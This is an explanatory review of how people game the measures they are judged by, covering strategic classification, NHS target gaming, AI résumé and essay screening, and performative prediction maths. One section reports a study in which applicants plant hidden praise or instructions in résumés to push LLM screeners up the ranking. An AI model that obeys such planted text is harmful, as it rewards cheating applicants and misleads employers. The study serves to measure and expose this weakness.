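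The definition implies that a grader can't reliably reward improvement without causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues prove this by showing that anyone who could always design rules that reward improvement could also use them to discover causes. For example, contributions and skill may be linked without anyone knowing which affects which. The designer is then asked for a rule that would improve skill if people could change only their contributions. Such a rule exists if contributions affect skill, but not if the influence runs only from skill to contributions. Whether one exists therefore reveals the direction of cause and effect, which ordinary records can't generally settle. The proof assumes that changing a cause in the right way always improves its effect on average.

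Guessing whether an incentive will produce gaming or real improvement is risky even when the answer looks obvious. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity.

Miller and colleagues show that a rule that scores people only on a symptom of quality can still produce improvement, if the easiest way to change the symptom involves changing a cause of quality. A grader therefore doesn't have to score only causes. That restriction would rule out nearly every exam, because a test mark is a result of skill and not a cause of it.

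Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) make the same point in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, with a chain in which one feature affects the outcome and the outcome affects another feature. Read it as practice, skill and test mark. A unit of practice adds one unit of skill, each unit of skill adds α points to the mark, and candidates can also fake points directly. If p is practice and q is faked points, the mark rises by αp + q. Yan and colleagues let the cost be p² + q², so the first bit of either activity is cheap and people do some of both. With a budget of 1, the best choice of practice is

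p = α ÷ √(α² + 1)

Candidates gain 0.89 units of skill when skill strongly affects the mark (α = 2) and 0.45 when the effect is weak (α = 0.5). A test that rewards skill more than tricks will therefore produce more skill, even though the mark itself has no causal effect.

### Learning from how people respond

*Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) argues that a grader who doesn't know what causes success may be able to find out by watching how people respond to the grading. Suppose a university's records show that students with good school grades do well, and so do students whose parents arrive at the open day in an expensive car. If the same students have both, the university can't tell from its records which matters, so it gives weight to both. Some families respond by renting better cars. The next year there are more expensive cars without a matching rise in success, so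 the university gives cars less weight when it updates its formula. Students who respond by working harder at school do succeed more often, so grades keep their weight.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that this process finds the true weights in a simple setting. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, each person spends a budget on the single feature that offers the best return, and the grader periodically refits its formula to all the data so far. When a feature loses its weight, people switch to another, so the grader eventually sees what happens when people change each one. A later section covers the dangers of refitting on data the grader has influenced.

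This does not contradict Miller and colleagues, because the grader here is running experiments. In Yan and colleagues' version, the grader does so deliberately, choosing rules that get people to change particular features. Under some assumptions about costs, it can work out the whole causal structure in as many rounds as there are variables, provided it already knows which variables are linked and no hidden factor influences two of them.

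The method can harm the people graded in the early rounds, because the rule they live with may reward the wrong things. Some families, for example, will have paid for cars that did them no good. The method also works only if the grader can see the true outcome, which is a serious limitation. A university learns within a few years how its students did, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done.

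Despite their paper's title, Bechavod and colleagues restrict their argument that gaming helps to cases where people really change the feature, such as by studying before an exam. The argument doesn't cover outright faking. A forged transcript raises the recorded grades without changing the student's ability. If enough applicants forged their transcripts, the university would see grades rise without any gain in success and could conclude that grades don't matter.

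### When people can choose either

Recent models let the same person choose between gaming and improving. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), people can also do nothing. Improving costs more than gaming but tends to raise the score more, though the effect of either is uncertain. People choose whichever option adds most to their chance of passing after subtracting its cost.

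For example, suppose passing is worth 1 to a candidate, gaming takes effort worth 0.2 and adds 5 or 10 points with equal probability, and improving takes effort worth 0.4 and adds 10 or 20 with equal probability. With a cut-off of 70, a candidate on 66 is certain to pass either way and picks gaming because it takes less effort. A candidate on 62 would pass only half the time by gaming, a net gain of 0.3, but always by improving, a net gain of 0.6. Candidates below 50 therefore do nothing, those on 50 to 64 improve, and those on 65 to 69, just below the cut-off, game.

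If the office raises the cut-off to 75, candidates who score 65 to 69 can no longer count on gaming, so they improve instead. The candidates who now game score 70 to 74 and can already drive. This matches Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's main finding, that a firm which anticipates people's responses sets a stricter cut-off and unintentionally steers unqualified people towards improvement. It gives graders a better reason for strictness than Hardt and colleagues' model does. However, candidates who score 50 to 54 would have improved under the old cut-off and now give up. If there is one candidate at each mark, five start to improve and five stop. Whether a stricter standard produces more good drivers depends on how many people are just short of the old cut-off and how many are far below it.

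In the doctoral thesis *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, Naggita (2026) studies how to set targets within people's reach and how to classify people who can both improve and game the classifier.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) assume that people who raise their features become as likely to succeed as those who had the same features all along, rather than sorting responses into gaming and real improvement. For a single score, they prove that under this assumption the most accurate cut-off is at least as high as the one that ignores people's responses and no higher than the one that treats every response as gaming. If those two cut-offs were 70 and 80, as in the driving example, the most accurate cut-off would be somewhere from 70 to 80.

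Their conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. It is plausible for a training course that teaches a skill, but false for a candidate who memorises the test route, because a mark of 70 on familiar roads no longer indicates the same driving skill. A grader would need to check the assumption by following up people who had recently raised their scores. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also assume that everyone who chooses to improve ends up qualified, and they tested their model on data built from credit score statistics, with simulated responses. Neither paper shows how often real people choose to improve.

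### Whether people know the rule and what it costs to meet it

The standard model assumes that people know the exact rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption and has people estimate an unpublished rule from examples they can observe. This matters a great deal to a grader who has raised the cut-off to allow for gaming. Suppose the driving test office secretly sets the cut-off at 80 while candidates still believe it is 70. Those on 60 to 69 feign enough points to reach 70, and fail. Those on 70 to 79 see no need to feign any, and also fail. Only 20 of the 50 candidates pass, and ten of those who fail are safe drivers. The stricter cut-off gives the right result only if honest people know they have to exaggerate.

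Real people often misjudge what a grader wants, as the job applicants who played down their intuition for an AI did. Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond in the best possible way. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to work out how to game Amazon's recommendations, which suggests that knowledge of a rule spreads gradually. They propose that a grader raise the cut-off gradually too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who may misunderstand both the rule and how their features affect one another. These people also stop making an effort once they are reasonably likely to pass, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's students always want a higher mark.

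Mistakes about costs can be just as damaging. If a feigned point costs 0.05 instead of 0.1, candidates can feign up to 20 points, and everyone from 60 up passes at the cut-off of 80. The office then passes the same ten unsafe drivers as before, and safe drivers also bear a cost. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the separable costs in Hardt and colleagues' model a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement, and allows people to differ in how much they value passing.

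Hardt and colleagues tested how much such errors matter, using review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of what spammers would lose by changing their posts were well off and there was only a little gaming. Spam is a favourable case because a spammer who removes the link from an advert loses most of the reason for sending it, so the grader can sensibly estimate the loss. It is harder to guess how much effort an applicant needs to sound analytical. The researchers who ran the phone experiment in Kenya measured directly how hard particular habits were to change, by paying people to change them. A test office could similarly pay a few candidates to rehearse the test route and then examine them on unfamiliar roads. This would show how much effort the extra marks took and whether any of them reflected better driving.

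## How people manufacture the figures they are judged by

To improve a figure without performing better, people have to change the conduct being measured, the record of it, when it is measured, or who is counted. All four happened in England's National Health Service (NHS) around 2000, when the government judged hospitals, family doctors and ambulance services against published targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects these cases, mostly from auditors, inspectors and a parliamentary committee.

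One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. The figures were accurate, since new patients did see a doctor sooner. But 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that is probably an underestimate.

Other hospitals changed what they recorded. They had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

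Surveys by the British Medical Association found that changes in timing were widespread. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government measured waits in accident and emergency departments. Some also kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and in many places patients could no longer book further ahead than that.

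The simplest way to change who is counted is to edit the waiting list. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine NHS organisations had "inappropriately" adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following an incorrect procedure made some of the changes, and others looked deliberate. Spot checks at 41 organisations the next year found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three, so wrong figures were usually not deliberate.

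### The eight-minute limit

From 2001 the government in England published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust (an NHS organisation that runs hospitals), and from 2002 for each ambulance trust. The stars depended heavily on a few key targets. Twelve hospital trusts got no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this a system of "targets and terror".

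Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Three of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–01, before the ratings covered ambulances, and 26 of 31 met it by 2004–05 (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). Wales had the same target but no star ratings, and its ambulances never reached 75%.

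Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement looked at how many calls each English trust had recorded at each response time. Normally the numbers tail off unevenly, with no jump at eight minutes. But at some trusts, responses piled up at eight minutes and surprisingly few took between eight and nine. Staff at around a third of trusts had "corrected" times by hand so that late arrivals counted as on time. One trust had a spike at every whole minute, but only because its staff were rounding the times they entered.

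The inspectors estimated that even the largest corrections had raised a trust's reported performance by at most 6%, whereas reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings did produce substantial improvements. Some of the methods were ordinary good management, such as the Essex service buying new vehicles and improving its staffing.

But the 6% covers only altered times, and trusts also decided which calls belonged in category A. The share of emergency calls they put there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Suppose a trust has 100 category A calls and reaches 60 of them in time. If its control room later downgrades 20 of the late ones, its score rises from 60% to 75% (60 out of 80) without altering any times. Staff at many trusts alleged that this kind of recategorising happened. The inspectors found hard evidence of it only once, but a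 government audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately and that some had recategorised calls after the job.

The improvement also did not extend to less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target. In every year from 2000–01 to 2004–05, only one trust reached 75% of these calls within eight minutes. They had a longer limit, of 14 or 19 minutes, but it counted for less in the ratings, and the number of trusts meeting it fell from 18 to 11 between 2001–02 and 2003–04. Holmström and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks would predict this pattern. Some trusts also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more patients within eight minutes.

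Bevan and Hood found gaming at between 7% and 33% of organisations, depending on the study. They argue that when a target has been met, central government cannot tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured work has suffered, whether staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or whether someone has falsified the data. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of accident and emergency patients spending less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. They conclude that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement across the NHS was genuine.

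### England compared with Scotland

England and Scotland offer a good comparison for hospital waiting lists because they had a common health policy until 1999, when the UK government handed responsibility for health in Scotland to a new Scottish administration. England then set a maximum wait for planned hospital treatment of 18 months by March 2001, and tightened it in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee but did not publish each hospital's waits or threaten managers' jobs. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the effect of the English targets if waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

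| Patients' waits, from shortest to longest | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 day longer |
| 25th percentile | 1 day longer |
| Median | No clear change |
| 75th percentile | 11 days shorter |
| 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Average | 13 days shorter |

The gain went to the patients who would have waited longest, as the policy intended. However, long waits in Scotland grew over the same years, so much of the 55 days is an increase that England avoided rather than a fall from its earlier level. Propper and colleagues think long waits would have grown in England too without the regime, because Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked it, followed a path like Scotland's.

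*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) found that the share of people on England's waiting list who had waited over six months fell by about 20% relative to Scotland, and the share who had waited 12 months or more fell by nearly 60%. The size of these estimates depended on the data used, partly because Scotland's published figures left out patients on a "deferred" list. The researchers therefore also checked unpublished data, and found a fall with every source.

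Planned admissions to English hospitals also rose by 11% relative to Scotland, with no significant change in emergency admissions or in how long patients stayed. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and by 2.1 points among emergency heart attack patients. Unlike response times, which had bunched just below eight minutes, waits did not bunch just below the maximum. The falling limit may explain this, because a hospital that let patients wait 14 months under a 15-month limit would have exceeded the limit when it dropped to 12.

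Propper and colleagues did find one kind of manipulation. Hospitals could suspend patients who were unfit or unavailable for treatment, which paused their recorded waiting time, or remove them from the list. The researchers measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of patients on its list who would breach the target unless treated within three months. They compared a hospital under heavy pressure with one under light pressure, where that share was about ten percentage points lower. They estimated that the hospital under heavy pressure admitted 400 more patients a quarter, removed 180 more from its list and suspended 70 more. That is about five patients taken off the active list for every eight extra admitted.

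Some of those removals were surely proper, since patients die, move away or get treatment elsewhere. Propper and colleagues counted the days from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself, so suspensions cannot explain the shorter waits in the table. But their count omits patients whom a hospital removed and never treated. They found no sign of harm in the death rates and concluded that the removals either reflected better management of the lists or were too small in scale to affect patients overall. They acknowledge that their measures of quality were crude and that removed patients may have received no hospital treatment.

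Researchers still disagree about whether the targets harmed other aspects of care. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* summarises a later study by the health economist Graham Cookson, who found that the targets cut waits but worsened other measures of quality, such as how many patients had to return to hospital. Death rates can improve while readmissions get worse, so both findings could be right. National death rates would not have revealed the 25 eye patients either. The evidence that waits really fell is strong, and much stronger than the evidence that no patients were harmed as a result.

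### Text planted for an AI screener

Job applicants have less power over the figures than a hospital does, since they can't edit the list of candidates, but they write the record that the employer scores. Some have begun adding text to their résumés, sometimes in white letters that a person would not see, to influence AI systems that rank applicants. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested how well this works. They gave two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, an advertisement for an IT support job and batches of ten invented résumés to rank. The planted text added no qualifications and either praised the candidate or instructed the model how to decide.

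When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one résumé contained planted text, DeepSeek ranked that candidate about four places higher, whether the text was praise or an instruction. GPT-4o-mini ranked the candidate only 0.6 places higher with praise, but 2.4 places higher with an instruction. The benefit shrank as more applicants planted text, and with DeepSeek it was close to zero once about 80% of the résumés contained it.

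Much of that decline is arithmetic. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and a résumé with planted text always beats one without. Before anyone plants text, each candidate's average place is 5.5. If one candidate plants text, that candidate comes first, an average gain of 4.5 places. If eight do, they share the top eight places, so their average place is 4.5 and their average gain is only one place.

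| Applicants who plant text (out of 10) | Average gain for those who do | Average loss for those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 places | 0.5 places |
| 5 | 2.5 places | 2.5 places |
| 8 | 1 place | 4 places |
| 10 | 0 | nobody left to lose |

The same decline would appear even if planted text fooled the screener every time, so a small benefit when everyone plants it doesn't mean the screener has become harder to fool. The last column matters more to an honest applicant, who in this simple case drops half a place when one rival cheats and four places when eight do. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on applicants who abstain. People who had no wish to cheat would come under growing pressure to join in, and once everyone had, nobody would be better off.

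Baxi and colleagues also mixed five candidates who had ten years' experience with five who had five years'. They describe less experienced candidates as occasionally outranking more experienced ones, which understates one of their results. When a single five-year candidate planted an instruction, DeepSeek moved that candidate up 6.5 places on average, compared with 2.6 for GPT-4o-mini. If DeepSeek otherwise ranked people by experience, a five-year candidate would have averaged eighth place without the instruction and risen almost to the top with it.

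These figures come from an experiment that used one job, short lists and two models, and measured the quality of candidates only by their years of experience. A real employer might also have a person read the top-ranked résumés. The experiment is therefore better evidence of when planted text works than of how often it gets someone a job.

### Letters that suit the machine

An applicant can also benefit from an AI screener's tendencies without planting anything. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 language models write cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates in a total of 414,000 evaluations.

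The evaluators broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, they favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash most and Llama-3.1-8B least. Both of the small models that people can run on their own computers, including Llama-3.1-8B, did badly. Some evaluators also favoured their own writing. The strongest predictor of a high score was how closely a letter's content matched the job advertisement, followed at some distance by how easy it was to read. Most of the preference therefore seems to come from ordinary features of the writing rather than a hidden signature of the model.

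When the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, the most favoured model's lead over the average fell from 0.45 to 0.12 on the researchers' measure. To test whether the remaining advantage could change who gets an interview, the researchers ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV alone, then added letters by one model for the top 25 and by another for the bottom 25. When everyone used the same model, random variation and the ordinary effect of adding a letter displaced about two candidates from the top 25. In the worst pairing, the difference in models displaced about two more, roughly doubling the number.

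Pagan and colleagues point out that one of the two resulting errors is more likely to be discovered than the other. A weaker candidate who gets through on a good letter will probably meet an interviewer, but a stronger candidate whom the screener rejects never does, and cannot know that the choice of writing tool made the difference. Many applicants in this position will not have been trying to game the screener. But if scores rise after applicants switch tools, the rise is still manufactured, because the candidates are the same people.

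Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, isolated the effect of presentation by keeping the facts fixed. They wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates and produced versions that were wordier, more polished, differently organised or slightly scrambled, as happens when software extracts text from a document. Six small, openly available models scored each version. Changing only the presentation changed which of two candidates scored higher in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. The model that was best at recognising the stronger candidate did so 78% of the time, but it still changed its decision in 29.6% of comparisons. Some changes corrected an earlier mistake, so these figures measure instability rather than error. Larger commercial screeners may be steadier. But when a decision depends this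 much on presentation, rewriting a résumé may raise the score as much as acquiring another skill, and it takes far less effort.

### AI-written essays and human readers

Human readers responded differently to AI-written text in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays and, from 2023, had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025 a commercial detector still classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of applicants (69% of international applicants and 39% of Americans). The detector had flagged almost nothing from the years before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of this.

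The essays improved after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, with smaller gains in substance. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. After allowing for around 400 characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimated the penalty at 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical applicant who used AI. When they also allowed for essay quality, the estimate rose to 2.6 points per essay, because better writing had offset part of the penalty. Differences they could not observe, such as how much an applicant cared about the programme, might still explain some of it.

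The admissions office did not run essays through a detector, so any penalty had to come from readers' own suspicions. Isley and colleagues tested five admissions officers on up to 100 essays each. Given one human essay and one written by AI, the officers would have picked out the AI essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for measured quality. Their suspicions were accurate enough to produce an average penalty for AI-written essays, but some applicants who wrote every word themselves probably lost marks too.

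Applicants kept using AI even though it seems to have hurt their chances. They could see that their essays read better and had taken less time, but rejected applicants could not tell whether the essay had counted against them. Like the people who played down their intuition for an AI assessor, they were responding to what they thought the grader would reward.

### When manufacturing costs less than complying

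What a hospital manager and a job applicant have in common here is a choice between two ways of reaching the same score, one of which is far cheaper. Manufacturing a figure costs less than earning it when

cost of manufacturing + (chance of being caught × penalty) < cost of complying

If manufacturing compliance costs $1, actually complying costs $20 and the penalty for being caught is $100, manufacturing it is cheaper on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 19%. A person can plant a line of text in a minute instead of spending five years gaining more experience. An ambulance service can change a recorded arrival time with a few keystrokes, while getting the ambulance there sooner may require new vehicles and different shifts.

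Trusts in the English health service had little chance of being caught manipulating their figures. They supplied much of the data that determined their own ratings, and nobody audited it systematically. Of the nine organisations that adjusted their waiting lists, five were discovered only after outsiders applied pressure. Inspectors had identified the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst for altered times, yet auditors later found that its control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 700 calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

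Checking the data is not enough if people have changed their conduct rather than the data. At the hospital that delayed eye patients' follow-up appointments, incident forms revealed the harm because staff had recorded on them what happened to patients. An employer who interviews the candidates an AI has shortlisted also checks directly for the quality the AI was meant to judge, but only in the people who made the list.

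People are likely to manufacture figures when it is easy, but they don't always do so. Hospitals under pressure to meet their waiting targets took patients off their lists, but they also treated many more people. In 2000 St George's Healthcare, a London trust, twice reported its own bad results in heart and lung transplants and stopped performing them before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre.

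## When a grader learns from people it has already changed

A driving test office that uses a model to forecast who will pass usually keeps it up to date by retraining, which means fitting the model again to recent results. But if candidates, instructors or examiners acted on the old forecasts, the recent results partly reflect those forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave machine learning a framework for this problem. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains on its records, it finds that such applicants do often default, but the records can't show how many would have repaid at a lower rate.

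### Whether a published forecast can come true

Economists argued about this long before machine learning. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because an authoritative public forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a public forecast can influence events and still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain their argument with a response function,

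y = R(ŷ)

where ŷ is the published forecast and y is the outcome that follows. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ.

Suppose a council publishes a forecast of the share of households that will obey a ban on watering lawns, and people are more willing to break the ban if they think everyone else is obeying it. If compliance is 0.9 − 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast, a forecast of 80% produces 50% compliance and a forecast of 40% produces 70%. Both forecasts are wrong, as Morgenstern would have expected, but a forecast of 60% is correct because it produces 60% compliance.

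Such a forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so the error must be zero somewhere in that range. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find this forecast when nobody knows R, or show that it is the best one to publish. This council would get more households to comply by wrongly predicting 40%.

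### Judging a model by the data it brings about

Perdomo and colleagues extended the problem from a single public number to a model that makes a separate prediction for each person. Their main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of people's features and outcomes once the model with parameters θ is in use. In ordinary machine learning, D is the same whichever model is in use.

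The performative risk of a model is

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

In words, it is the model's average loss on people as they are once the model has affected them. (E means the average, and Z is one person's data.) The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. The framework then has two ways for a model to be "best", where arg min means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest:

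performatively optimal: θ_PO = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

performatively stable: θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that would result from using it. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss when all models are judged on the data that resulted from using the stable model.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose that, without any forecasts, 70% of candidates from North driving school and 30% from South would pass. The test office publishes a forecast of each school's pass rate, which raises or lowers candidates' confidence. A school's pass rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points its forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points below. South's figures mirror North's, so the table shows only North.

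| Model | Forecast for North | Candidates from North who pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before the office published forecasts | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right. The optimal model exaggerates North's pass rate by nearly 7 points, yet it has the lowest error, because its forecasts make results at each school more uniform and therefore easier to predict. (How a grader can profit from changing people in this way is the subject of the next section.)

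The office is unlikely to find the optimal model by looking at its records. On the data produced by the stable model, a forecast of 83% has a higher error (0.194) than the model already in use (0.188). Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it has produced, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative.

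### Retraining until nothing changes

Perdomo and colleagues call the usual form of retraining repeated risk minimization. At each step, the grader fits the model that would have done best on the data produced by the previous one:

θ_{t+1} = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ)

In the driving school example, the forecast for North goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%, and approaches 75%. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

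Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does, and that it reaches the same stable model from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much people's data change when the model changes. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels.

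The smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, which determines the direction in which training adjusts the parameters. The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a change in the data can shift that point.

These limits together give the condition. If the model changes by one unit, the data change by at most ε, so the slope changes by at most εβ and the lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining changes the model by less than the one before. If the ratio is 0.5, the distance to the stable model at least halves each time, so after ten rounds it is less than a thousandth of its starting value.

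Without these limits, retraining can cycle without settling. Suppose a clinic forecasts how full its waiting room will be, and everyone stays away if the forecast is half full or more but comes if it is lower. When the clinic forecasts a full room, nobody comes. It retrains and forecasts an empty room, and everyone comes. The forecasts alternate forever, each with a squared error of 1, the largest possible. A constant forecast of one half would have an error of only 0.25, but it isn't stable, because everyone would stay away and retraining would change the forecast to zero.

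Even when retraining settles, the resulting model may be bad. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model and an optimal one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this limit can be too wide to rule anything out, and that the only stable model can be the worst one available.

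Their example has a single parameter θ, which we can restrict to between −1 and 1, and data z that always equal εθ. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, which meets the condition for retraining to settle. For any given z, the model with the lowest loss is θ = z, so each new model is three quarters of the last. Once deployed, a model's loss is −0.25θ². (Only comparisons matter here, so a negative loss is fine, and lower is better.)

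| Retraining round | Model θ | Loss on the previous model's data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each retraining appears to reduce the loss when measured on the data available at the time. In the first round, the predicted loss falls from −0.25 to −0.28, but the actual loss rises to −0.14. Further retraining raises the loss until the grader reaches θ = 0, which has the highest loss of any model in the range. In this example, retraining leads to that model whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β.

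Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic built this case to show what is possible, and it isn't evidence of how often retraining does harm in practice. They also prove that if ε is below γ/2β and the population responds in a sufficiently regular way, the performative risk is bowl-shaped. A grader can then find the optimal model by trying small changes and measuring the real results, though this may be slow.

### When everyone complies or nobody does

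A simpler example shows how little we can learn from a grader's accuracy. Suppose a grader tells everyone the same predicted chance that they will comply with a rule. Everyone complies if the figure is above one half, and no one does if it is below. At exactly one half, each person decides by tossing a coin.

| Forecast | People who comply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.09 |
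| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

A forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, meaning that the outcome happens as often as predicted. It is also performatively stable, meaning that it is the best forecast for the data it produces. When half the people comply, any constant forecast q has an average squared error of 0.25 + (q − 0.5)², which is smallest when q is 0.5. Yet that error of 0.25 is the worst of any forecast the grader could have made. The forecast also explains none of the variance, because it doesn't help predict who will comply.

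Forecasts of 0 and 1 are also calibrated and stable, and both have zero error. Minimising the grader's squared error therefore doesn't favour a world in which everyone complies over one in which nobody does, although the people who wrote the rule would care a great deal about the difference.

Retraining could lead to either world. If the grader starts with a forecast of 0.6, everyone complies and the next forecast is 1. If it starts with 0.4, nobody complies and the next forecast is 0. A forecast of 0.5 would be stable if the grader retrained on perfect data, but with 1,000 people tossing coins, the chance that exactly 500 comply is only about 2.5%. Otherwise the next forecast is slightly above or below 0.5, and in the following round everyone complies or nobody does. A few coin tosses would decide the whole population's compliance rate, and the grader's records would show perfect forecasts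 from then on.

### Calibrated forecasts can always be found

The all-or-none response isn't continuous, so the 1954 argument doesn't cover it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the need for continuity and also shows how to find the forecasts. He uses a demanding form of calibration called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average within many groups as well as overall. For features x, forecast p and outcome y, the requirement is

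|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ a small tolerance, for every test c in a chosen collection

A test might assign 1 to candidates under 25 whose forecast was 80% and 0 to everyone else, then check whether about 80% of the first group passed.

Perdomo's method uses algorithms that forecast one case at a time and update as results arrive. Some of these keep their calibration errors small even when an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they also keep them small when people react to forecasts, however abruptly. After n rounds, the grader keeps all n versions of the model and picks one at random for each new prediction. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves it. The method applies when forecasts affect people's outcomes but not their features.

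This largely answers Morgenstern's claim that such forecasting is impossible. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that pass a suitable set of these tests are performatively stable. But he shows that such forecasts may be useless. In his example, a forecast of 50% or less makes the true chance one percentage point higher than the forecast, and a forecast of more than 50% makes it one point lower.

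No single forecast matches the compliance rate it produces here. A grader can still pass the calibration tests by switching at random between 50% and a figure just above it, because the errors cancel out. Its average squared error is then about 0.25, the highest available. If it always forecast 0%, 1% of people would comply and its error would be only 0.01. But that forecast would fail a strict calibration test because it is one percentage point off, while the random forecasts would pass despite explaining nothing. Calibration is therefore useful when someone needs to take a probability at face value, but it is a poor reason to prefer one grader to another if the graders affect the people they score.

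### Stability without assumptions about people

The condition ε < γ/β limits how strongly people can respond to a model, and many real responses break it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. A tiny change in the forecast can decide whether a pupil gets help, and data from Wisconsin show a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off.

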